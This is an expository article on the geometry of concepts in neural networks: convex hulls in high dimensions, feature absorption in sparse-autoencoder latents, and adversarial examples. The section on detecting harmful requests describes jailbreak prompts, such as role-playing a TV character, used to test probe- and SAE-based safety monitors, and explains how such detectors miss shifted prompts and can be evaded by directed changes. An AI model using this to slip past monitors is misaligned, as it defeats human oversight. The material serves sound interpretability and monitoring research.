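Finding good convex pieces can take a great deal of computation even when the whole shape is known. Geometers call the search for the largest convex piece of a polygon the potato-peeling problem, because it resembles cutting a convex potato out of a misshapen one with as little waste as possible. The fastest exact method for a polygon with n corners that may have holes takes on the order of n⁸ steps, according to Crombez, da Fonseca and Gérard (2018), in *Peeling Digital Potatoes*. Doubling the number of corners therefore multiplies the work by 256. *Peeling potatoes near-optimally in near-linear time* (2014) gives a randomised method that can find a close approximation with far less computation.

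Covering the whole polygon with as few convex pieces as possible is harder. *Peeling Rotten Potatoes for a Faster Approximation of Convex Cover* (2026) gives a method that also takes about n⁸ steps, but it guarantees only that the number of pieces is within a factor of roughly log n of the minimum. The previous best method with that guarantee took about n²⁹ log n steps. These results all apply to flat shapes with known outlines. The makers of a classifier know a concept's extent mostly through examples, and usually in many more than two dimensions.

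### Changing the coordinates

All these difficulties depend on both the concept and how we describe the cases, as in the earlier example of people under 16 or over 65. If we describe each home by its distance from the school instead of its map position, the ring becomes the interval from 0.5 to 1, which is convex. The shell in 100 dimensions becomes the same interval.

A neural network can compute a new coordinate in its early layers, but some methods need far more units than others. One method copies the slices. Each unit responds only to cases beyond one flat boundary, and the next layer accepts any case that activates at least one unit. This design covers 99.9% of the ring with 34 units but would need many millions for the 100-dimensional shell. Another method targets the same region by squaring each of the 100 coordinates and adding the results, which gives the squared distance from the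 centre. Each square depends on only one number, so a modest group of units per coordinate can approximate it, making this the only practical method of the two in 100 dimensions.

Training favours such a coordinate only if the network needs it to classify the examples. If the makers draw random examples from the whole disc, about a quarter fall in the hole, and the network has to separate them from the ring. If they draw from the whole 100-dimensional ball, practically none fall in the hole. A network that accepted everything would then make no training errors, so training would not teach it to use distance. The makers would have to collect examples from the hole deliberately, which they can do only if they know it is there.

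The exceptions also need to have something in common. A single measure of distance works for the shell because the hole surrounds one centre. If the exceptions are scattered without a pattern, no simple coordinate separates them all, so a network can do little except learn them one by one.

A change of coordinates can also make a convex set non-convex. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, imagines two neurons that respond to an object's position along a line. Each responds most strongly at its own preferred position and less on either side. As the object moves from one training example to another, the pair of responses traces a curve. The positions in between all lie in the convex hull of the two examples on the original line, but all fall outside it in the space of the two neurons' responses.

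### How many examples fill a region?

Even if a concept is convex, the hull of the makers' examples may cover only part of it. The hull grows as they add examples, but in high dimensions, covering most of the concept can take more examples than anyone could collect.

Suppose the concept is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Any point z in the hull is a weighted average of the examples, so the product z·z is the same weighted average of the products of z with each example. At least one example x must therefore satisfy

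z·x ≥ z·z

This holds exactly when z lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the concept to x. The smaller ball has a radius of at most 0.5, so it fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the full ball. With N examples, the hull lies inside the union of N such balls, so it covers at most N/2ᵈ of the full ball. In 100 dimensions, a million examples cover less than one part in 10²⁴, whichever examples the makers choose. Covering half the ball takes at least 6 × 10²⁹ examples.

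Random examples in a shell are just as isolated from each other. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) gives a limit on the number of random points below which probably none lies in the convex hull of the rest. By its formula, with up to about 10¹⁴ random points in the 100-dimensional shell, the chance that none does is more than 99%.

Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed that, for random points in a d-dimensional ball, the threshold is around 2^(d/2) points, give or take a factor that grows much more slowly. With far fewer points, almost certainly none lies in the convex hull of the others, while with far more, almost certainly at least one does. For 100 dimensions, 2^(d/2) is about 10¹⁵.

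Bárány and Füredi's threshold marks when the first example falls inside the hull of the others, which happens long before the hull covers most of the ball. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) instead cites their theorem as showing that a new random case almost certainly falls inside the hull once there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples, or about 10¹³ for 100 dimensions. By the bound above, the hull of that many examples covers less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the ball. Bonnet and colleagues give the threshold for a new case as about d^((d+1)/2), or 10¹⁰¹ for 100 dimensions. This correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' general point that new cases in high dimensions almost always lie outside the hull.

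The number also depends on where the examples come from. Bonnet and colleagues give thresholds for several sources. The formulas describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows without limit, so the values for 100 dimensions are only rough guides.

| Source of the examples | Threshold in d dimensions | Value for 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Random corners of a cube | (2/√e)ᵈ | about 2 × 10⁸ |
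| Bell curve in every direction | e^(d/2) | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| Random points in a ball | d^((d+1)/2) | about 10¹⁰¹ |

The corners of a cube are its most extreme points, so including one extends the hull a long way. Even when examples are drawn from all over the shape, the cube needs far fewer than the ball. The number grows exponentially with dimension for the cube and faster than exponentially for the ball, according to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020). If a concept has a limited set of archetypes, as Fel and colleagues propose, collecting them would be much more efficient than collecting typical cases.

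Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples*, find a similar pattern across a wider range of distributions. They calculate how many examples are enough for the hull to contain nearly every new case. The number is smallest for distributions that often produce extreme values and largest for those with a hard outer limit, such as the ball. Even in the best case, it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That many examples are sufficient but not always necessary, and for the ball, their number is far above Bonnet and colleagues' threshold.

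### Testing the hull on real images

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real data. They took ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, and recorded the 512 activations it computes for each image. They then kept a random subset of these activations and checked whether each test image fell within the hull of about a million training images.

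The hull contained 90% of the test images with 10 activations, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Adding a dimension can move a point out of a hull but never into it, so the share with all 512 activations can be no higher than about 1%.

Training hadn't brought the images into the hull. With 30 activations from an untrained copy of the network, 3% of the test images were inside, compared with 22% with 30 random combinations of the original pixels. Balestriero and colleagues also generated artificial data along a curve that bends through many dimensions. Although a single number locates each point on the curve, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through.

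They conclude that networks almost always extrapolate, that is, classify cases outside the hull of their training data. They argue that, because these networks often perform very well, whether a new case falls inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will handle it.

Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with the mathematics but argues that they looked for the hull in the wrong space. He trained small networks on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and examined the last hidden layer, which had 128 units. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to reduce those 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. To see how much information survived, he fed the reconstructed activations back into the original network and measured its accuracy.

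Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the accuracy about the same. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images, compared with about half when using 16 numbers. The better networks also tended to need fewer numbers.

The two sets of results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, most test images fall inside the hull with eight or ten dimensions, and far fewer do with 16 or 20. The studies differ in which dimensions they count. Ten activations chosen at random discard most of what the network computed, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot's eight dimensions keep nearly everything needed to classify the images. His compression is also nonlinear, so a straight line in the compressed space can be a curve in the original layer. His result suggests that training can find coordinates in which training images surround new ones, at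 least for small networks and simple images. He didn't test ImageNet, which has many more kinds of image.

### Outside the hull but correctly classified

Zhao and colleagues describe the probability that a new case falls outside the hull as the region a learning algorithm has not learned. This is true of an algorithm that accepts only cases inside the hull of its examples, the narrowest convex rule that fits them. Most classifiers use wider rules. A linear probe, for instance, can accept cases far from any example.

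Suppose the cases fill a ball in 100 dimensions and the concept is "the first coordinate is positive". Even with a million positive examples, a new positive case is almost certain to lie outside their hull. But a linear probe that has roughly found the right direction will classify nearly all new cases correctly. A case outside the hull is further out than every example in some direction. With so many directions, this is almost bound to happen, and most of those directions have little to do with the concept.

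A case can also be inside the hull and still be misclassified. The homes that qualify for the school bus surround the school, so a home next to the school would be inside their hull but too close to qualify.

Bonnasse-Gahot found that the distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor of whether a network classified a test image correctly. He tested this in the 16-dimensional compressed space, where about half the test images were inside the hull. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict correct classification across his networks and datasets. Images close to a training example were usually classified correctly even outside the hull, and images far from any example were more likely to be misclassified even inside it. The pattern was less consistent for the networks that performed worst on the colour photographs.

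These results are averages over ordinary test images. They don't guarantee that any particular case near the training data is safe, because in a high-dimensional space an error can lie very close to a correctly classified case.

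## Gaps in the concept detectors found inside networks

Researchers mostly use linear probes or the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect concepts in a trained network. They can test these detectors on labelled cases to measure how much of a concept each one covers and find some of its gaps. The gaps in SAE latents are easy to overlook, and some exist because training rewards them.

### How a probe and a latent draw their regions

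Researchers train a linear probe on labelled cases, and its learned region lies on one side of a flat boundary. They train an SAE without labels. Each SAE latent computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, as a linear probe does, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The latent is active wherever the total is above zero, so in this standard design its learned region also lies on one side of a flat boundary. Each latent also has an output direction, which the SAE multiplies by how active the latent is. The SAE adds up the results to reconstruct the activations.

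Some SAE designs keep only the few latents with the highest totals. Whether a latent is on then depends on the other latents' totals, so the region where it is on can have several separate pieces. Suppose three latents have totals of 1, 2 − x and 2 + x at position x on a line, and the SAE keeps the top two. At x = 0 the totals are 1, 2 and 2, so the first latent is off. At x = 2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so it is on, and the same happens at x = −2. The first latent is on wherever x is above 1 or below −1, and off in between.

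Latents have no labels, so researchers have to match them to concepts after training. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well latents detect the first letter of a token (a word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit). Every token's first letter is known, so misses are easy to count. They trained a probe for each letter on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and picked the latent whose input weights pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe. They then compared each probe with its latent on tokens held back from training.

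None of the SAEs performed as well as the probes. SAEs with few latents active at once tended to have latents with low coverage and few false alarms, while SAEs with many active tended towards the opposite. One latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of flagged tokens that start with S. If the latent never raised a false alarm, an F1 of 0.81 would mean it covered 68% of the S-tokens.

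### The word "short"

The latent for "starts with S" responds to most tokens that begin with S but not to "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active on that token. Its output direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe (1 would mean the same direction), about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S signal.

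To check that the network uses this signal, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the network's preference for S far more than switching off any other. After they removed the S component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the network had the information that "short" starts with S, but the latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not respond to it. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the more specific latent represents the first letter in this case instead of the general one.

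Researchers often interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but this can easily miss absorption. For a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, they would see such words. To find the gap, they would have to check words starting with S that don't activate it.

Low coverage also matters when developers use latents to change a network's behaviour. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a token's first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. With the best SAEs, the network often named the new letter instead. But the averages don't show how much the results varied between tokens. The change worked completely on some and had no effect on others.

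### Why training rewards the hole

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. The directions were at right angles to each other. The first concept was present in 25% of cases and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts appeared independently, an SAE with four latents learned one for each concept and made no mistakes.

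They then made the second concept appear only alongside the first, just as the word "short" always starts with S, while keeping it in 5% of all cases. The latent for the first concept did not activate when the second was present. Since 5 of every 25 cases of the first concept also contained the second, the latent's coverage fell from 100% to 80%.

To keep latents sparse, training usually puts a penalty on their total activity, and the hole lowers this penalty. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", each of length 1. An ordinary S-word has the activations u, and "short" has u + v. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and give the two latents these weights:

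| Latent | Input weights | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | u − δv | u |
| "short" | v | v + δu |

On an ordinary S-word, the first latent has an activity of 1 and the second has 0, which reconstructs u exactly. On "short", the first has an activity of 1 − δ and the second has 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

This is also exact for any δ. But the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when δ = 1, which makes the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. With the toy model's frequencies, the average activity of the two latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

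The proof compares only SAEs with weights of this form. It also lets the second latent's output direction grow longer than 1, but Karvonen and colleagues say the standard design keeps every output direction at a fixed length. With the length fixed at 1, the "short" latent needs an activity of √2 instead of 1 under full absorption, and the average falls only to about 0.27, so training still rewards the hole, but a little over half as much.

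The "starts with S" latent still covers a convex region of activation space, with no holes, but training has tilted the region's flat boundary so that "short" falls outside it. If every common S-word has its own direction, training can exclude each one with another small tilt. A single flat boundary in a high-dimensional space can therefore exclude a long and apparently arbitrary list of words.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the first concept vary slightly, its latent still activated on cases that contained both concepts, but at 0.22 instead of 1. It did not activate when the first concept was at three-quarters of its usual strength. When they let the second concept appear without the first 5% of the time, the latent's activity on shared cases was 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the shared cases in the first experiment but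 catch them in the second.

Absorption appeared even in an SAE that had no penalty on activity and instead kept the average number of active latents fixed. In that experiment, the second concept was present in 60% of the cases where the first was present. If the absorption were complete, the general latent would cover only the remaining 40%.

### Counting absorbed cases

To measure absorption in real networks, Chanin and colleagues first allowed for harmless ways of dividing a concept. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which together cover the letter. They counted an extra latent as part of the main group if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but every latent in the main group missed, and switched off latents to find which one carried the letter instead.

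A token counted as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe got right. Every SAE tested had some absorption, including hundreds of publicly available ones for Gemma and others trained for the study on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once, and it varied widely between letters.

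These rates are probably too low, because the measure doesn't count cases in which several latents act together or the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the network has copied the first letter to the position where it outputs the answer, so switching off latents at the original token has little effect.

*SAEBench*, the set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, has a revised measure that includes partial absorption and works at every layer. Instead of switching latents off, it calculates how much each one contributes to the signal in the probe's direction. Let M be the contribution of the main latents and A the combined contribution of all other latents that add to the signal. If M is smaller than the signal in the network's own activations, the token's score is

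absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe gets nine out of ten S-words right, and the S signal in the network's activations has a strength of 10 in each of those nine.

| Words | Main latent (M) | Other latents (A) | Score for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun, sea, salt, sand, soup | 10 | 0 | 0 |
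| silver, stone, sister | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| short | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| sphinx (missed by the probe) | 0 | – | left out |

The overall score is (3 × 0.5 + 1) / 9, or 28%. *SAEBench* subtracts this from 100% and reports 72%, so that higher numbers are better. By the earlier measure, only "short" is absorbed, so the rate is 1/9, or 11%. The main latent is active on eight of the ten words, so its coverage is 80%. These figures are not interchangeable, because the 28% includes three words that the main latent is active on, and both absorption measures leave out "sphinx", which it is not active on.

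The revised measure can also miss a gap when the SAE has lost part of the signal altogether. If the main latent supplied 1 of the 10 units for "stone" and no other latent supplied the rest, A and the score would both be 0. But the published settings count every other latent that adds to the signal, however little, so some of the measured absorption may come from latents that happen to point slightly in the probe's direction.

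### Designs that reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs are the most successful attempt so far to reduce absorption. Their latents form nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest group has no other way to supply the S signal, and its reconstruction gets worse. Training therefore no longer favors absorption between groups, although it can still favor absorption between two latents in the same group.

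Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption among the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but more in every other design. The advantage was clearest with 40 to 200 latents active at once, the range researchers normally use, and often disappeared above 200.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to improve on this by keeping the most useful latents from one training run to the next. After each run, they ranked the latents in the smallest group by how much they affected the network's prediction of the next word. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect, fixed those latents' input weights, and retrained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, they selected 197 latents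 that they had kept in both of the last two rounds.

New SAEs built around these latents matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several *SAEBench* measures, particularly absorption. But when few latents were active at once, the new SAEs' latents became much harder to interpret. Training can also change which inputs activate a latent even when its input weights are held fixed, because it can still adjust the constant that sets the latent's threshold. Two SAEs can therefore share a latent that points in the same direction but covers different cases.

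An SAE's gaps can also change when developers alter the trained network. Developers often prune a network, deleting many of its weights to reduce the computing resources it needs. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights from the main parts of Gemma-2-2B. The original SAE had absorption scores on the pruned network comparable to those of an SAE trained specifically for the pruned network.

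*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) reports that pruning damages SAEs most when the method simply removes the smallest weights, and much less when it also takes into account how active each input is. The middle layers were the most sensitive under every method. The paper also reports that overall scores can hide the damage, since an SAE could score 0.99 for reconstruction while 5% of its latents behaved incorrectly. Anyone relying on a latent to detect a dangerous behaviour would need to retest it after pruning.

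### Detecting harmful requests

First letters are convenient for measuring gaps, but missing one does no harm. In an informal 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a concept that matters for safety, whether a user is asking a chatbot to help with something harmful. They compared probes that used all the activations in one layer of a Gemma 2 model with probes that used only a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less able to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

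They trained on 4,046 prompts, taking the harmful ones from one published collection and the harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added four jailbreaks, which are texts intended to trick a chatbot into complying. One asks the model to play a character in a television show. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as ones asking how many words a harmful request contained. A jailbroken request counted as harmful even if the chatbot complied.

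The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from different collections and included two new jailbreaks and two new disguises for harmless requests, such as asking for text in capital letters. The original probe scored almost perfectly on both familiar and shifted prompts.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | failed to fit even the training data | much worse than the probe |
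| About 20 SAE latents | performed well | distinctly worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to have lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, it also did significantly worse on the shifted prompts than a probe trained on the original activations.

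The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the main test. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to rely on them. The near-perfect result also covers only two new jailbreaks, so it can't establish how well the probe would work on the many others that users might invent.

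### Many concepts and several kinds of shift

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar pattern across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which makes it less likely that the single concept was just an unlucky choice for SAEs. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they chose the detector that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods to choose from and once with SAE probes added.

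With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They didn't meaningfully improve performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, they did no better than an ordinary linear probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the research, describes these results as substantially more negative than the team's earlier ones.

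Eight of the tasks also had test sets of 300 examples each that differed systematically from the training data. In three, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the text, and in others they altered the spelling or form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary linear probes generally handled these changes better than SAE probes did.

To find out why scores were weak on shifted data, researchers gave an AI model short descriptions of the eight latents that mattered most for a task and asked it to rank them by relevance. In a task about the phrase "living room", the model ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in a task about questions and answers. These gains are modest on a scale where 0.5 is guessing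 and 1 is perfect, so irrelevant latents explain only part of the weakness. A relevant latent can also fail after a shift if, for instance, it responds to mentions of living rooms only in English.

Like the results for the collapsed-lung model, the results in this study measure ranking, not coverage at a fixed threshold. A shift in the data can sharply reduce coverage without affecting the ranking. Suppose positive cases score 6, 7 and 8, negative cases score 1, 2 and 3, and the detector flags anything above 5. If a shift lowers every score by 3, the positives still rank above the negatives, but the detector misses all of them. A developer who moves a detector to new data therefore has to check its threshold as well as its ranking.

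### One direction and one threshold

A probe or latent gives each case a single score, but some concepts have a shape that one score can't capture. For example, suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. A flat boundary crosses the plane of the circle in a straight line, which can only separate consecutive days from the others.

If a network represents the days of the week as points in order around a circle, a linear probe could learn "weekend" but not "Monday or Thursday". Any line with Monday and Thursday on one side also has Tuesday and Wednesday, or Friday through Sunday, on that side. A single line can pick out only 44 of the 128 possible sets of days, counting the empty set and the whole week. A probe might do better if the days also differed in directions outside the plane of the circle.

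A single latent can have difficulty covering even one day of the week. A latent that points towards Wednesday might give a typical Wednesday a score of 1. Tuesday and Thursday, each about 51 degrees away on the circle, would then score 0.62. If the network represents some Wednesdays at only 60% of the usual strength, they score 0.60, and a threshold low enough to catch them also lets in ordinary Tuesdays and Thursdays. The angle around the circle would still identify every Wednesday, but a single latent doesn't measure that angle.

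Several latents can often cover such a concept better than one. If each day has its own latent, a detector could accept either Monday or Thursday. Karvonen and colleagues test groups of one, two and five latents, since earlier research suggests that networks can spread a concept over several. Absorption can increase the number needed, because every absorbed word may need its own latent. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a network's behaviour may take many more latents than researchers expect.

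Input length causes a similar problem for thresholds. Smith and colleagues generally got the best results by taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens would trigger a false alarm 1% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens would trigger one 63% of the time. To bring the rate for the longer prompt down to 1%, the developers would have to raise the threshold until only one harmless token in a million crossed it, and the detector would then miss some harmful requests it had caught before.

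### Is the gap in the network or in the tool?

A detector can miss a case because the network doesn't represent it or because the tool fails to detect it. The word "short" is a clear example of the second cause. The network could name the word's first letter, the probe could detect it, and switching off the SAE's "short" latent showed that the SAE encoded the information there.

A probe on the original activations detected harmful requests where SAE latents did not, which also suggests a gap in the SAE. But Smith and colleagues think the network may have no single basic concept of harmful intent. The probe might combine many simpler concepts, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. Either way, the probe is the better tool for detecting harmful requests.

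Gaps in the network are harder to demonstrate. Gemma-2-2B is good at naming the first letter of tokens of any length, but Chanin and colleagues found that it spells whole tokens less accurately as they get longer. A detector for the fifth letter might therefore miss some long words because the network never computed their spelling. Karvonen and colleagues got different results with Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and say this is probably because it has weaker representations of spelling, professions and other concepts they tested.

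A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as switching off a latent and checking whether the network's answers change. A failed probe is less informative. The network may lack the information, but the probe may also have been trained on too few examples or applied to the wrong layer, or the concept may not be separable by a flat boundary.

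If the network represents the cases that a concept detector misses, developers can replace a latent with a probe, add more latents or give a probe more varied examples. If the network doesn't represent those cases, no tool that reads its activations will find them, so developers have to train the network to recognise them or check the text with a separate system.

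## How rare missed cases come to be reached

If a detector misses only one case in a million, most people who use it will never encounter a missed case. But the missed cases can still matter if they lie close to ordinary ones, because a slight change to an ordinary case may then turn it into one the detector misses. They can also matter if a search favours them, as with the mushroom pickers paid by the kilo.

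### Two spheres

An image network can classify a photograph correctly and then misclassify a copy whose pixels differ so slightly that people see no change. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples. To look for their cause, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, set networks a task simple enough to analyse exactly. (The paper is better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*.)

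In one experiment, a network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and half the points lay on each. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched the spheres for errors and found some. A random point on the inner sphere was on average only 0.18 from the nearest error.

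This is very close compared with the usual distance between points on the sphere. Among 10,000 random points, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives the median distance between two random points as √2 times the radius, or about 1.41 here. If the concept is "on the inner sphere", random testing could not distinguish the network's coverage from 100%, yet nearly every case had a missed case nearby.

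With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although this doesn't prove that none existed. With 100, the nearest error was about 0.7 away.

A simpler network shows how such errors can arise. It squares the coordinates and adds them up, the method that suits a shell in many dimensions. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it places a point on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

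The network classifies every point correctly only if every weight α lies between about 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. If one weight is 1.2, an inner point entirely along that coordinate gets a total of 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere. But a random point's distance is spread over all 500 coordinates, so its total depends on the average weight, and weights that are too high cancel out weights that are too low. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million examples, most of its weights were outside the correct range, but it made no errors on 20 million random points.

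With an unlimited supply of new examples, the same network learned a perfect solution. But when the researchers started the network with correct weights and trained it further, errors reappeared even as its average loss fell, because the training rewarded average performance.

### How far away can the errors be?

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that it gets wrong, and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

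Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve value exceeds with probability μ. The proof uses an older geometric result about which set of a given size is furthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. The answer is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat boundary. Errors arranged in any other way are on average at least as close.

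For an error share of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is 4.75. Dividing this by the square root of 500, which is about 22.4, gives an upper bound of about 0.21 on the average distance, roughly a seventh of the distance between two random points.

Random points can rarely land in the cap and still be close to it, for the same reason that one convex piece covers so little of the 100-dimensional shell. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 0.045 from zero. The cap starts at 0.21, nearly five times as far out, so random points almost never land in it, but the distance to it is still small. In three dimensions, a cap with a millionth of the sphere's area would be about 1.3 from a random point on average.

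As the error rate falls, the maximum average distance to the nearest error grows very slowly. It is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. Doubling it again would take an error rate of about one in 10²¹. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the average distance was close to this maximum wherever they could measure the error rate. On this task, the networks could have been much safer against small changes only if they had made fewer errors.

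A small random change is still very unlikely to reach the cap. A random step of length 0.21 moves a point only about 0.01 towards it, because most of the step goes in other directions. Nearby gaps are therefore most dangerous when the change is directed, as when a person tries to evade a detector or a program adjusts its output to get a better score.

### From spheres to photographs

The limit assumes that cases are spread evenly over a sphere, but real images are not. Images of handwritten digits, for example, vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a set that contained 1% of the digit images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of only 1.3. The errors are therefore closer than the geometry of the digits requires.

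Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They looked for a region that contained a given share of the images but that few others could enter if each pixel value changed by at most 8/255 of its range. Their best region contained 14% of the test images, and 29% were either inside it or could be moved into it by such a change. A network trained to resist these changes misclassified a similar share of unaltered photographs, 12.7%, but 53% of photographs altered to fool it. Geometry alone could therefore account for only a little over half of its failures on altered photographs.

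For digits, the result depended on how the researchers measured change. With a limit on the change to each pixel, 8.3% of images were inside their best region or within reach of it, only slightly better than the 10.7% for an existing network. With a limit on the straight-line distance, the figures were 2.1% and 20%.

These estimates probably overstate how much geometry explains, since a better search could find a region that is harder to enter. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reports such an improvement. But a region that is hard to enter may not resemble the errors of any classifier people could train. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that finding the true limit requires the images' labels, which the earlier estimates ignore.

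### Training against nearby errors

Robust training, also called adversarial training, trains a network on the worst nearby version of each example instead of the example itself. It has made networks much harder to fool, but progress has been slow even on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the best accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 photographs from 71% to 74%, using 300 million synthetic training images. The best accuracy on the unaltered photographs is nearly 100%. The researchers measured how accuracy on altered photographs grew with more data and larger networks, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the high-end chips of the time.

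In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the altered photographs. About a tenth of the changes had made the original label wrong, so that a picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like one. Such a picture is outside the extent of "horse", so a network that rejects it isn't making a mistake. Robust training usually assumes that every image within the permitted distance keeps its label, but this result shows that the assumption can fail even for tiny photographs.

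*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 75.3% of altered photographs correctly, about a point above Bartoldson and colleagues' result, although the catalogue's newest entries for this test date from 2024. It classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Across four tests, robust networks were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of exactly the same design. Robust training can therefore prevent some errors on slightly altered images while causing new errors on unaltered ones.

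Larger networks and more data also help somewhat, even without robust training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models on changes such as masks, image corruption and unfamiliar artistic styles. Using ten times as much training data reduced the rate of successful attacks by 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%, but the models still did worse than people.

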